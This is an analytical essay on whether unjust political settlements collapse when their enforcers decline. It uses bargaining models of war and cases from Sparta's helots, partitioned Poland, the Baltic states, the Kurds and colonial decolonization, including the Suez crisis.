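Trust is hardest to establish while power is shifting. In Powell's model, a war permanently destroys part of the disputed good. Suppose the valley yields 100 units a year and a war would reduce this to 80. The larger people have a 20 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 50 percent chance from next year on.

If the guarantor's side fights now, it can expect 80 percent of the 80 units left after a war, or 64 a year. If it waits, it will have to offer the larger people what they could then expect from a war, which is half of 80, or 40. That leaves it with 60 of the 100 units a year. If it discounts each later year by 5 percent, it does better by fighting now, even if waiting would let it keep all 100 units in the first year.

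Both sides would prefer a deal in which the larger people took 30 a year for ever. The larger people would get more than the 16 they can expect from a war now, and the guarantor's side would keep 70 instead of 64. But next year the larger people could threaten war and demand 40. The guarantor's side foresees this, so it does not believe their promise to stop at 30. Fearon stressed that a declining state in this position fights because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack.

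A third party strong enough to enforce the promise would solve the problem. A guarantor might enforce a bargain between two small peoples, but if the guarantor is itself a party to the bargain, there may be nobody strong enough to hold both sides to it.

The size of the shift matters. In Powell's condition, two sides that care enough about the future will fight if

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*

where Δ is the rise in the stronger-growing side's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the good that war destroys. In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which exceeds 0.2. If the larger people's chance rose only to 40 percent, the left side would be 0.16, and the guarantor would do better to wait and concede.

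A slow decline makes peaceful revision more likely than a sudden one does. If the wronged side's chance of winning a war rose from 20 to 50 percent by one point a year, and both sides discounted the future by 5 percent a year, the guarantor could adjust the terms annually and would never gain by fighting.

A concession can itself shift the odds of winning a war if the land in dispute has military value. Powell's examples include Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. In a later model by Fearon, which Powell adapted, a state may give up territory slice by slice without ever choosing to fight, as long as each slice changes the odds only slightly. Losing a ridge or river crossing can change them sharply. In Powell's version, if war destroys a fifth of the disputed good, losing such a position must raise the rival's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage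 points to make war certain. So the larger people might get the whole valley one field at a time, but meet resistance when they seek the pass where the garrison stands.

Politics inside the guarantor can also block a bargain. A ruling faction might expect to lose office if it concedes the port but keep it if it wins a war. The faction may then prefer a war that leaves the country worse off, because no rival faction can credibly promise to compensate it after it loses power.

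### Striking early

Copeland explained major wars mainly by the fear of decline. He disputed the claim, which he found in Organski and Gilpin, that rising states start them. He argued that a state still gaining strength should wait, since it can get what it wants more easily later. In his account, the state most likely to start a major war is the one that has the strongest military but expects to lose its lead.

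Copeland argued that the danger is greatest when such a state believes its decline will be deep and unavoidable. It may foresee this while its army is still supreme, because a rival has a stronger economy or more people and resources to build on. If there are several great powers, the declining state needs a marked military lead before it can risk a war against the rest, but if there are only two, it may attack when the other is roughly its equal. He held that German leaders started both World Wars only once they saw their country's decline coming, and that declining powers brought on all seven earlier major wars he examined.

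The evidence for 1914 is more mixed than this suggests. *Decline or Renewal?* (Zelikow, 2019) cites the diary of Kurt Riezler, an aide to the German chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg. On 7 July 1914 the two men discussed how quickly Russia's military power was growing. But Zelikow thinks Bethmann was trying, without much thought, to support Austria-Hungary, not planning a preventive war. If so, fear of decline made the crisis more dangerous even though nobody had yet decided to use the crisis as an excuse for war.

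Copeland wrote about wars among great powers, but a guarantor could apply the same reasoning to the people living under its settlement. The great power in the valley might use its last years of superiority to disarm the larger people or drive them away from the port. Decline could then make an unjust settlement harsher before anyone was strong enough to revise it.

Guarding a settlement indefinitely can also tempt a guarantor to strike, even if it expects deterrence to work. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union forever might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. The government might then have to consider, he wrote, whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. The United States chose to keep paying for deterrence.

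### Withdrawing

A guarantor that does not want to pay or fight can leave. Gilpin, who stressed the risks of retrenchment, thought declining powers seldom tried it. In *Graceful Decline?*, MacDonald and Parent (2011) tested this view on eighteen cases since 1870. They considered a great power to be in acute relative decline if its rank among great powers by share of economic output fell and stayed lower for at least five years.

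*Resurrecting Retrenchment*, International Security's brief on the study, reports that the declining power retrenched in eleven to fifteen of the cases, or 61 to 83 percent, depending on how strictly one defines retrenchment. Democracies were about as likely to retrench as other states. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four cases.

Declining powers increased their military spending by 2.2 percent over five years, compared with 8.4 percent for other great powers, and slightly reduced their forces while the others expanded theirs. They were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Those in steep decline signed about twice as many new alliance agreements as the average.

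Six of the fifteen powers that retrenched later regained their old rank, while none of the three that did not retrench regained theirs. This is weak evidence that retrenchment restores strength, because even if each of those three had a 40 percent chance of recovery, there would be about a 22 percent chance that none recovered.

The prospects of the people under an unjust settlement depend largely on how the guarantor retrenches. The larger people's chance of winning rises if the guarantor withdraws its garrison and nobody replaces it, but may hardly change if the guarantor hands the garrison to an ally or arms the smaller people before leaving. MacDonald and Parent found that declining states often shifted burdens to others in this way, so retrenchment must be more common than the abandonment of settlements.

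MacDonald and Parent revised their list to sixteen cases for their 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*. In a review, Zelikow accepted the book's core argument but objected to its measure of decline. Because the measure counts only changes in economic rank, it shows no decline in the United States during the 1970s, or in China during the Great Leap Forward, when tens of millions starved. It also leaves out Germany's fear of Russia in 1914. MacDonald and Parent replied that their measure is objective and that the alternatives do not work across different times and places. Zelikow preferred a list of periods when governments themselves debated their decline. He expected such a list to include many more examples of successful retrenchment, but China's response to the Great Leap Forward was more aggressive, including an attack on India.

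MacDonald and Parent also found that the faster a power fell, the more drastically it tended to retrench. But Powell's and Copeland's arguments suggest that rapid decline should make an early war more likely. The two claims may apply to different moments. A state is most tempted to strike before it declines, while it still has its advantage. Once it has dropped in the rankings, it may have missed its chance. Many of the eighteen cases also involved powers that had never been dominant, so they provide little evidence of how a hegemon would behave.

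A guarantor that retrenches successfully may regain its strength. After military defeat and revolution in 1904 and 1905, Russia cut its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. By 1912 its recovery had astonished Europe, and in Zelikow's account it left Russian leaders determined not to back down in the next Balkan crisis.

A revision won while the guarantor was weak might not survive such a recovery. Suppose the larger people gained half of the valley at even odds, and the guarantor then recovered until the larger people's chance of winning was back to 0.2. The guarantor's side would have a 0.8 chance of winning, so after subtracting 0.2 for losses from fighting, a war would be worth 0.6 to it. Since it holds only 0.5, it would fight to take land back.

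## Which unjust settlements ended when their enforcer weakened?

Sparta held the people of Messenia in bondage for about three centuries and lost them within two years of a single defeat. Poland ceased to exist as a state in 1795 and regained independence in 1918, as the three empires that had divided it collapsed. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940 and recognised their independence in 1991, a few months before it broke up. All these peoples had rebelled before, against stronger enforcers, and failed. These cases are among the best evidence for the decline thesis, though other conditions had also changed by the time they succeeded.

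### The Messenian helots

Messenia lies in the south-west of the Peloponnese, across Mount Taygetus from Sparta. The earliest surviving account of its conquest is by the poet Tyrtaeus, who wrote that the Spartans' grandfathers had occupied it after a twenty-year war. Van Wees's *Conquerors and Serfs* places these events around the early seventh century BC.

The Spartans made many of the inhabitants helots, unfree farmers who had to hand over part of every harvest. Each year Spartan officials declared war on the helots so that a citizen could kill one without religious guilt. In or before 425 BC, the Spartans asked the helots to choose the men who had served Sparta best in battle, promised about 2,000 of them freedom, and then killed them. Scholars disagree about how brutal Spartan rule usually was, as a 2005 review of *Helots and Their Masters in Laconia and Messenia* notes. Even if the milder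 accounts are right, the helots could reasonably reject a system that left them unfree from birth.

Sparta enforced this system with its own army and, when necessary, its allies' troops. After an earthquake in about 464 BC, helots and two free subject communities rebelled and fortified themselves on Mount Ithome. According to Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* (1914 translation), the Spartans could not storm the mountain and called in their allies, including the Athenians, who were known for siege warfare. The Spartans soon sent the Athenians home because they feared the Athenians might side with the rebels. In the tenth year the rebels surrendered on terms that gave them safe passage out of the Peloponnese but made anyone who returned the slave of his captor.

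The earthquake gave the rebels a chance, but Sparta's other alliances survived it and nobody sent the rebels an army. Athens later settled the exiles at Naupactus, on the Gulf of Corinth, and during the Peloponnesian War it used some of them to raid Messenia from a fort at Pylos. Helots deserted to the raiders, but no general revolt followed. According to Pausanias's *Description of Greece* (1918 translation), the Spartans drove the exiles from Naupactus after Athens lost its fleet at Aegospotami, and most went to Libya.

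By then Sparta was running short of citizens. It had sent 5,000 to fight the Persians in 479 BC, but a century later it probably had little more than a thousand. At Leuctra in 371, the Thebans under Epaminondas killed about 400 of the 700 Spartan citizens who fought. In the winter of 370–369, according to Luraghi's *The liberation of Messene* (2008), Epaminondas led the armies of Thebes and its allies, together with those of Argos, Elis and Arcadia, into Sparta's home territory. They failed to take Sparta itself and went on to Messenia, where ancient writers mention no resistance. There Epaminondas founded the fortified city of Messene at Mount Ithome, and the Thebans invited the exiles back. Sparta lost a third of its territory, more than half its arable land and most of its helots, as Kennell notes in *Agreste genus*.

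Sparta's shortage of citizens and its defeat both came before the loss of Messenia, so the decline thesis is not circular here. But Theban ambition explains the liberation about as well as Spartan weakness does. Madson's *Lyric Messene* borrows the historian Josiah Ober's comparison of Messene to the seasonal forts that Greek armies built in enemy country as bases for raids. Messene was a permanent version with a city inside it, and it kept Sparta poor. Because decline is relative, the rise of Thebes and the fall of Sparta were partly the same event. The case cannot show whether Spartan weakness would have freed Messenia without a Theban army.

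Messene still needed protection afterwards. Pausanias writes that fear of Thebes at first kept the Spartans from attacking. When another war drew the Thebans away, the Spartans attacked, and the Messenians held out with help from Argos and Arcadia before allying with Philip of Macedon. As the bargaining model predicts, a guarantor that recovers may try to take back what it lost. The Messenians kept their land partly because they found new backers in time.

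### Poland

Russia, Prussia and Austria divided up the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, one of the largest states in Europe, in three stages between 1772 and 1795. Nobles governed the Commonwealth and most of its peasants were serfs, so it was hardly a just society. But neither the nobles nor the serfs had freely agreed to foreign rule, and the partitions left them without a state through which to object.

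Russia, Prussia and Austria often distrusted one another, but all three wanted to prevent the return of a Polish state, because one restored in any of their shares of Poland would have claimed the other two. When Poles rebelled against Russia in 1863, Prussia agreed to let Russian troops pursue them across its border.

A Polish state existed again briefly while Napoleon dominated Europe. After defeating Prussia, he created the Duchy of Warsaw in 1807 from most of Prussia's Polish lands, and two years later he added land taken from Austria. The duchy depended on him, and after his defeat the Congress of Vienna divided its land again in 1815, giving the largest part to the Russian tsar as a kingdom with its own constitution and army.

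That army joined a rising in November 1830 and fought the Russians in open battle for most of a year. After it lost, the tsar abolished both the army and the constitution. The rebels of 1863 therefore had to fight as guerrillas. Britain, France and Austria protested to Russia on their behalf but sent no troops, and Russia had crushed the rising by the end of 1864.

Russia was at the height of its prestige in 1830, but by 1863 its economy was falling behind those of Britain and France, and it had lost the Crimean War seven years earlier. This decline did little to help the Poles, because Russia was still far stronger than they were.

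The partition also had three enforcers, so the failure of one might not have been enough to end it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each empire had a 10 percent chance of collapsing in any given decade. If the collapses were independent, all three would fall in the same decade only once in about 10,000 years. But the First World War, in which Russia fought Germany and Austria-Hungary, made their collapses far from independent. Russia collapsed in 1917 after military defeats and revolution. Austria-Hungary broke up in the autumn of 1918, and Germany signed an armistice on 11 November, the day Józef Piłsudski took command of Polish forces in Warsaw. The new state's borders took until the early 1920s to settle, through a peace conference, local uprisings and a war with Soviet Russia.

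Collapse is only part of the explanation, because the common front that had kept Poland divided broke up before two of its three members did. The enforcers had begun competing for Polish support while they were still fighting. In November 1916, Germany and Austria-Hungary proclaimed a Polish kingdom in land captured from Russia, partly because they wanted Polish recruits. Russia's new government accepted Polish independence in principle in March 1917, and President Woodrow Wilson made it one of America's war aims in January 1918. Germany's defeat still mattered a great deal, because the kingdom proclaimed in 1916 would probably have been a satellite.

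Germany was not in the kind of long decline that Gilpin described, either. In 1914 its economy was still growing quickly, and four years later it had lost a war. If the decline thesis is about a slow loss of power, Poland supports it less well than the dates suggest, because subjects can also be freed when a rising power risks a war and loses.

The Poles also had political parties, clandestine schools, lobbyists abroad and soldiers who had fought in the war, so they could form a government within days. But they could not keep their neighbours weak, and in September 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union, both rearmed, divided Poland again.

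### The Baltic states

In the secret protocols of August and September 1939 that set out the new division of Poland, Nazi Germany also assigned nearly all of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania to the Soviet sphere of influence. The Soviet Union occupied the three countries in June 1940 and organised rigged elections. The resulting parliaments asked to join the Soviet Union, which annexed all three in August. Their citizens had no free vote on losing their independence, and within a year the new authorities were deporting thousands of them.

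Germany occupied the Baltic states from 1941, and the Soviet army returned in 1944. Tens of thousands of people then took to the forests to fight it, many hoping that the West would soon go to war with the Soviet Union. The West sent a few agents, but the Soviet security services caught most of them. In March 1949 the authorities deported about 90,000 people from the three countries, including many farming families who had been feeding the partisans. The partisans were fighting a state that had just defeated Germany and was willing to empty whole villages, and their organised armed resistance was largely over by the mid-1950s.

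By the late 1980s the Soviet economy was stagnating, oil revenue had fallen, and the army was leaving Afghanistan after a costly war. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, relaxed censorship and allowed contested elections, which Baltic independence movements won. In August 1989, on the fiftieth anniversary of the Nazi-Soviet pact, between one and two million people formed a human chain across Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Lithuania declared its independence restored in March 1990. The Soviet government responded with an economic blockade, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in Vilnius. The Soviet government recognised all three states that September, after hardliners failed to overthrow Gorbachev. The last Russian garrisons left in 1994.

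The Soviet army of 1990 was much better equipped than the army of 1949, and it could probably have held the three small Baltic republics for some time. The biggest change was in the government's willingness to use it. Gorbachev's reforms were partly a response to decline, so decline may still have been an underlying cause, but a different leader might have responded with more repression. The Baltic movements also helped bring down the state that had annexed them, by showing other republics that they could defy Moscow.

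The Baltic states had diplomatic backing from abroad, though no foreign army helped them. In July 1940 the United States declared that it would not recognise the annexation, and many other Western countries did the same. Baltic diplomats kept working in Washington for half a century. In January 1991 Boris Yeltsin, who led the Russian republic within the Soviet Union, publicly sided with the Baltic states, which made it harder for Moscow to order a larger crackdown.

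It is hard to tell how much the diplomatic support mattered. All fifteen Soviet republics became independent in 1991, including those in Central Asia, where more than 90 percent of voters had backed preserving the union in a referendum that March. Once the union had collapsed, a republic did not need a long-standing claim to become a state. But the Baltic states' claim helps explain why they left first and why other governments treated them as restored states rather than new ones.

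### Enforcers that fell while the injustice stayed

Helots worked land in Laconia, Sparta's home territory, as well as in Messenia, and many of the Laconian helots also rebelled after Leuctra. Kennell thinks most of the helots who went over to the Theban army must have been Laconian. But so many others answered a Spartan call for volunteers, in return for a promise of freedom, that their numbers alarmed the Spartans. The revolt then faded or the Spartans suppressed it.

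Laconian helots remained unfree for generations. In the late 220s BC King Cleomenes III, short of money for a war against Macedon, sold freedom to 6,000 helots at a price only the better-off could pay. Neither he nor any other Spartan reformer tried to free the rest. In 195 BC, 176 years after Leuctra, the Spartan ruler Nabis had helots beaten to death because he suspected they planned to desert to the Romans. Many historians credit Nabis with freeing the helots, but Kennell argues that the slaves he freed probably came from other groups. Fewer than ten ancient sources cover the whole period, so no account of it is secure, but the Greek geographer Strabo wrote that the helot system lasted almost until Roman rule.

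Kennell attributes this to the Laconian helots' lack of any collective identity, real or invented, to set them apart from their masters. Geography may explain as much, since Epaminondas could not take Sparta, and when his army left, the Laconian helots were still within a short march of the Spartans. A mountain range and a walled city protected the Messenians from their former masters. Paul Cartledge, a historian of Sparta, also points to the Messenians' more concentrated settlements, which would have made it easier to organise a revolt.

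The Kurds came closer to a formal revision but did not get one. Most lived in the Ottoman Empire, which had abolished their self-governing principalities in the nineteenth century and was defeated in the First World War. In the Treaty of Sèvres of August 1920, the Allies planned autonomy for a mainly Kurdish area east of the Euphrates. Its people could then ask the League of Nations for independence within a year, and Turkey would have to accept their independence if the League judged them capable of it.

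The Treaty of Sèvres never came into force. Turkish nationalists under Mustafa Kemal rejected it, made terms with France in 1921 and defeated the Greek army in 1922. The Allies had to negotiate a new treaty at Lausanne in 1923, which contained nothing about Kurdish autonomy. The Kurds, who were not consulted, ended up divided mainly among Turkey, Iraq, Syria and Iran. Several Kurdish risings in Turkey failed between 1921 and 1938.

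The Ottoman Empire had collapsed, but within three years Mustafa Kemal's Turkey replaced it as a more determined enforcer. Britain and France had other interests in the region and would not fight Turkey for the Kurds. Some Kurdish leaders wanted a state and others wanted autonomy, and many tribes fought on Kemal's side, partly because they feared Armenian rule. Kurds in northern Iraq did gain self-rule after 1991, when Iraq had just lost a war and American, British and French aircraft kept its air force out of the area.

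### Choosing cases by outcome

Messenia, Poland and the Baltic states are famous because they became free, so anyone looking for support for the decline thesis will think of them first. As Geddes explains in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, researchers who study only cases with the outcome they want to explain can find what those cases share, but can't tell whether the same feature is just as common where the outcome never occurred. She tested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and the conclusions changed every time.

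The danger is particularly great with decline, because guarantors decline so often. Suppose they spend 60 percent of their time in relative decline, and that decline has no effect on revision. If a historian picked three revisions at random, there would still be about a 22 percent chance that all three had happened under a declining guarantor. If she picked them because they had, the match would be no evidence that decline leads to revision.

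Adding Laconia and the Kurds helps, but these cases were hand-picked too. Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used computer simulations to compare rules for selecting cases, and found that some are much more reliable than others for drawing causal conclusions. A better test would use a full list of unjust settlements or a random sample of them, but no agreed list exists, partly because people disagree about which settlements were unjust.

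They may also disagree about what counts as one case. David Collier and James Mahoney observe in their article *Insights and Pitfalls* that disputes over selection bias are often about how to define the outcome and which cases to compare. Sparta's defeat led to a large but partial revision if helotage was a single settlement, or to one success and one failure if Messenia and Laconia were separate settlements.

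The failed uprisings are more informative than the famous successes alone because they make it possible to compare the same people at different times. The table lists both, along with the two cases in which the injustice remained.

| Attempt | State of the enforcer | Outside help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messenia, c. 464 BC | Shaken by an earthquake, most allies loyal | None during the siege | Rebels exiled |
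| Messenia, 370–369 BC | Badly defeated | Large allied army | Lasting freedom |
| Laconia, 370–369 BC | Badly defeated | Allied army that soon left | Still unfree |
| Poland, 1807 | Prussia defeated | Napoleon | Partial revival until 1815 |
| Poland, 1830 | Strong | None | Crushed |
| Poland, 1863 | Weaker than in 1830, still far stronger than the rebels | Diplomatic protests | Crushed |
| Poland, 1918 | All three collapsing | Victorious Allies | Independence until 1939 |
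| Baltic states, from 1944 | Near its peak | A few agents | Crushed |
| Baltic states, 1990–91 | In crisis and reluctant to use force | Diplomatic support | Independence |
| Kurds, 1920–23 | Collapsed, then replaced | Promises in a treaty | No autonomy |

### Was decline necessary or sufficient?

An enforcer's decline did not always end the unjust settlement. Laconian helots were still unfree nearly two centuries after Sparta's defeat at Leuctra, and the Ottoman collapse did not bring the Kurds autonomy. A defender of the thesis could fairly reply that Sparta was still strong enough to control Laconia, and that Turkey was a new and strong enforcer. But these replies reduce the thesis to the claim that a settlement falls when nobody is both able and willing to uphold it, which is close to true by definition.

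It is harder to tell from these cases whether decline was necessary. No revolt in the table succeeded against an enforcer at full strength, which is some evidence that revising a settlement by force requires a weakened enforcer. But nearly all the attempts were revolts or wars, so they do not show whether a strong enforcer might have conceded without a revolt or war. Cases from the end of overseas empires might give a different answer. The three successes cannot settle the question either, because they were chosen partly for the enforcer's decline.

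Comparing attempts over time supports the weakest version of the claim, that an enforcer's decline makes revision more likely. Poles failed to win independence in 1830 and 1863 but succeeded in 1918, and the Baltic peoples failed after 1944 but succeeded in 1991. Literacy, mass politics and foreign opinion about self-determination also changed between these attempts, so the enforcer's weakness probably does not fully explain the later successes.

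Outside backers mattered in nearly every success. Thebes supplied an army, the Allies defeated two of Poland's three rulers, and Western governments gave the Baltic states little more than legal recognition. Backing achieved much less against an enforcer that was still strong enough to resist, as the Messenian raiders at Pylos found. It also ended when the backer lost interest or strength. The Poles lost the Duchy of Warsaw when Napoleon fell, and the Kurds lost their treaty when the Allies decided it was not worth a war.

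A people that had kept its claim alive was better placed to use an opening. Poles and Balts had leaders ready to govern and a territory that foreigners already associated with them, whereas Kurdish leaders disagreed about what to ask for. But this factor is easy to overrate in hindsight, because successful peoples get to write their histories. Scholars still argue over how much of Messenian identity survived under Spartan rule and how much the Messenians invented after their liberation in 369 BC, too late to have helped bring it about. Madson suggests that both happened.

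## Did colonial empires end because their rulers declined?

By the United Nations' count, about 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, lived in dependent territories in 1945. Today fewer than 2 million do, in 17 territories. Decolonization changed the political status of more people than any other revision on record. Researchers can also list, for any given year, the colonies that stayed dependent as well as those that became independent. They therefore don't have to choose cases by outcome, unlike anyone who starts from Messenia or Poland.

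The UN's list of colonies mainly covered the overseas territories of Western states and left out the Soviet republics. The UN also removed Puerto Rico in 1953, when the United States argued that the island now governed itself. Puerto Rico has about 3 million people, more than all the territories still on the list combined. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, an encyclopedia article, notes that its position can be described as either colonial dependency or free association. In New Caledonia, which is still on the list, a 2024 French proposal to give more settlers the vote set off riots in which at least fourteen people died, as Cooper (2025) recounts in *Decolonizing Decolonization*.

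Colonial subjects had good reason to reject colonial rule. They had little or no say in who governed them, and their rulers denied them rights that citizens in Europe enjoyed. This objection applies less clearly to the first wave of independence, which ran from 1776 to about 1830 and freed most of the Americas. Except in Haiti, where enslaved people rebelled, the leaders were mostly descendants of European settlers. For Indigenous and enslaved people, independence often meant only that these leaders ruled them instead of a distant European government.

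The second wave of decolonisation covered most of Asia, Africa and the Caribbean after 1945, and this time settlers usually opposed independence. Thirty-three African colonies became independent between 1957 and 1966. Colonial rulers fought long wars in Indochina, Indonesia, Algeria and Angola, but withdrew from most other colonies with little organised violence.

### Age and timing

According to an old French maxim, colonies are like fruit that falls from the tree when ripe. If so, a colony should become more likely to break away as it ages. In *Global Patterns of Decolonization, 1500-1987*, Strang (1991) tested this idea on the Western overseas empires.

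Strang used event history analysis, which measures how often something happens among those to whom it could still happen. If there are 100 colonies at the start of a year and 3 become independent during it, the rate for that year is 3 percent. Strang calculated the rate for each calendar period and for colonies of each age, without assuming how it would change with either.

The rate at which colonies became independent varied greatly over time but hardly at all with a colony's age. For example, Britain seized Jamaica in 1655 and made Uganda a protectorate in 1894, and both became independent in 1962, after 307 and 68 years of British rule. In the first wave of decolonization, Virginia was 169 years old when it declared independence and Georgia was 43.

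Strang inferred that the main causes lay outside the colonies. Three factors helped explain why the rate of decolonization changed: the presence of a hegemon, the rise of anticolonial political discourse, and the spread of independence from one colony to another, within and between empires.

A colony's age is only a rough measure of what was happening inside it, though. Schools, newspapers and trade unions grew in many colonies during the same decades, whether Europeans had arrived in 1655 or 1894, so their effects would show up as differences between periods. Ghana's independence in 1957 also encouraged movements elsewhere, so the 33 African cases amount to fewer than 33 separate tests.

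The finding about age does little to weaken the decline thesis, since a colonial ruler's decline is a cause outside the colony. The finding about hegemons is harder to reconcile with it.

### The colonial ruler and the system's leader

Albert Bergesen and Ronald Schoenberg in 1980, and Boswell in a 1989 study of colonisation since 1640, linked the shrinking of colonial empires to periods when one state dominated the world economy. They linked expansion, including the scramble for Africa after 1880, to periods of rivalry between states. These findings conflict with the decline thesis, under which colonies should break free when great powers are weak.

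The explanation summarised in *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization* starts from the hegemon's interest in open trade, which Krasner also stressed. An open world market lets the hegemon reach foreign customers more cheaply than governing and garrisoning colonies would. Other countries' empires obstruct this trade because their rulers can reserve colonial markets for themselves, so the hegemon has a reason to welcome the collapse of those empires. When its lead shrinks, several powers compete on more equal terms, and each has reason to seize territory before a rival can close it off.

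A colony's status thus depends on two powers. Its own ruler keeps it in the empire, and the leader of the wider system can help or hinder that ruler. The table covers both.

| Period | Colonial rulers | Leader of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1808–25 | Spain and Portugal, both invaded by Napoleon | Britain, gaining strength | Most of Latin America independent |
| 1880–1914 | Several competing European powers | Britain, with a shrinking lead | Europeans divide up Africa |
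| 1919–39 | Britain and France, weakened by war | None willing to lead | Few colonies independent |
| 1945–66 | Britain, France, Netherlands and Belgium, weakened by war | United States, dominant | Most of Asia and Africa independent |
| 1974–75 | Portugal, worn out by three colonial wars | United States, with a shrinking lead | Portugal's African colonies independent |

Relative decline alone does not explain why colonial empires ended. By Krasner's figures, Britain was already losing its lead in trade in the 1880s, but it took more of Africa than almost any other country, and its empire was largest after the First World War. Portugal fits the explanation even less well, since it was the first country on Modelski's list to lose its leading position, in the sixteenth century, yet it held Angola and Mozambique until 1975.

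The argument from hegemony rests on only two hegemons, Britain and the United States, and each rose to dominance through a general war that badly weakened the colonial rulers. Napoleon's armies occupied Spain and drove the Portuguese court to Brazil. Germany overran France, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, and Japan then took most of the European colonies in Southeast Asia. A strong hegemon and weak colonial rulers appeared together both times, so the timing alone cannot show which mattered more.

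Portugal's last colonies became independent after American hegemony had ended, by both Wallerstein's date and Boswell's. Officers tired of the colonial wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon in April 1974, and the new government gave up the colonies. The case is only a partial check, but an exhausted ruler could evidently give up its colonies without a hegemon at its peak.

The encyclopedia article also states that Britain and the United States avoided building empires during their hegemonies. This overstates Britain's restraint, since it annexed New Zealand in 1840 and the Punjab in 1849. Britain recognised the new Spanish American republics in the 1820s, when their ports were opening to British trade, but it continued to rule India.

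American policy was just as selective. In 1949 the United States threatened to withhold aid from the Netherlands unless it gave up Indonesia. By 1954 the United States was paying most of the cost of France's war to keep Indochina, because communists led the independence movement there. A hegemon could help either a colony or the empire that ruled it, depending on whether the colony's independence suited the hegemon.

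### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government owned 44 percent of the company, and most of the other shareholders were French. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would attack Egypt, and that Britain and France would then land troops on the pretext of separating the two sides.

Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French paratroops landed on 5 November. They were winning easily when Britain called a ceasefire the next day. President Eisenhower opposed the invasion, which he feared would push newly independent countries towards the Soviet Union. The United States had already helped pass a ceasefire resolution in the UN General Assembly.

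The United States could also put pressure on Britain through its currency. Traders were selling pounds, and the Bank of England had to spend its dollar reserves to keep the exchange rate fixed. Britain lost $279 million in November, about an eighth of its reserves. It needed credit from the International Monetary Fund, and the United States would not support the request until Britain promised to withdraw. The fighting had also blocked the canal, and Washington held back emergency oil supplies. Britain announced its withdrawal on 3 December and had about $1.3 billion of IMF credit within days.

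The United States forced Britain out by raising the cost of fighting, *c* in the bargaining model, until victory was not worth having. Britain's chance of winning on the battlefield, *p*, stayed high.

That required both British decline and American strength. In 1900, Britain lent money to the rest of the world and could have ignored such pressure. A weaker United States might not have been able to apply it, or might have needed Britain's friendship too much to try. France was less exposed because it had arranged its own IMF credit in time, in October, and Britain had not. A general measure of national power would not show this difference. France's leaders wanted to go on, but they stopped because they could not continue without Britain.

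The Suez crisis is weaker evidence about why colonial rule ended than is often assumed, because Egypt was already a sovereign state. Before the invasion, Britain had also left Sudan, agreed to independence for Malaya and set a date for Ghana's. The crisis may have hastened later withdrawals, but it cannot explain these earlier decisions.

### Did empire stop paying?

Colonial rulers might also have left because conquest brought in less than it once had. New technology, such as steamships and machine guns, lets one side expand cheaply, but the advantage fades as the technology spreads, much as in Gilpin's theory. Soldiers' wages also rise with wages at home. Economic development makes land and minerals a smaller part of a country's wealth, and a government that can buy copper on an open market has less reason to hold a mine by force.

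In an invented example, a colony yields 10 units a year and requires 100 soldiers who cost 0.08 each, so the ruler makes a profit of 2. If the ruler's economy then grows until soldiers cost 0.16 each, the garrison costs 16 and the ruler loses 6 a year. The ruler now has a strong financial reason to leave, though it is richer than before and may not have weakened relative to any rival.

This explanation fits the timing in western Europe, which gave up most of its colonies during the fastest economic growth in its history. It also fits Portugal, which was among the poorest colonial rulers and kept its colonies longest, although Portugal was a dictatorship, which may be another reason it kept them.

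A fall in the value of colonies cannot be the main reason Europeans gave up the many that were never profitable. Most of the colonies they acquired after 1880 mattered little to them as markets or sources of raw materials, according to *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*. Britain had taken many of its territories to protect the route to India, and that route became less important to protect after India became independent in 1947.

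### Local movements

Rulers had little reason to consider leaving a colony until people there resisted, although every theory so far places the decision in the ruling country's capital. Many of those who resisted were teachers, clerks and wage workers, groups that colonial rule had created. They learned what rights European citizens had and found that they were denied the same rights.

Strang's *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization* (1994) argues that this gap between citizens and subjects undermined the British and French empires. As voting rights and welfare expanded at home, the contrast with the colonies grew. Governments were unwilling to make colonial subjects full members of the nation, but they also found it distasteful to crush movements that had taken their principles from Europe.

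Many of these movements did not initially seek a separate state. Cooper argues that most political leaders in French Africa after the war wanted to turn the empire into a federation or confederation of equals. Léopold Sédar Senghor, later Senegal's first president, wondered what independence could mean when peoples depended on each other so much. True equality would have given millions of Africans a claim to French wages, benefits and votes. Independence cost France less, which may be one reason the colonies became independent.

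Tesser's *Rethinking the End of Empire* is more sceptical about nationalism's role. She studies new states from 1770 to 1970 and argues that most nationalists belonged to a small elite, while many local leaders wanted autonomy and a secure place for themselves. In her account, great powers often mistook mixed unrest over land, religion or pay for a national movement, and responded by recognising a new state. She also denies that major wars had made empires unworkable.

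Her warning is useful against histories that turn every riot into a step towards independence, but it can be taken too far. The Algerian nationalists tied down more than 400,000 French troops. By 1960 the French army had broken up much of the guerrilla force inside Algeria, yet France still left in 1962. A movement could succeed without winning militarily if it made staying expensive and divisive enough for the ruling power.

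### Changing ideas

Ideas about legitimate government changed too. *The Inner Incompatibility of Empire and Nation* argues that a king could rule many peoples without contradiction because his authority came from none of them. A government that claims to rule in the name of the people has to explain why some peoples do not count. Britain, France and the United States faced this difficulty and also set up colonial legislatures where their subjects could raise it. Strang's 1990 event history analysis, covering 1870 to 1987, likewise linked independence to wider citizenship in the ruling country.

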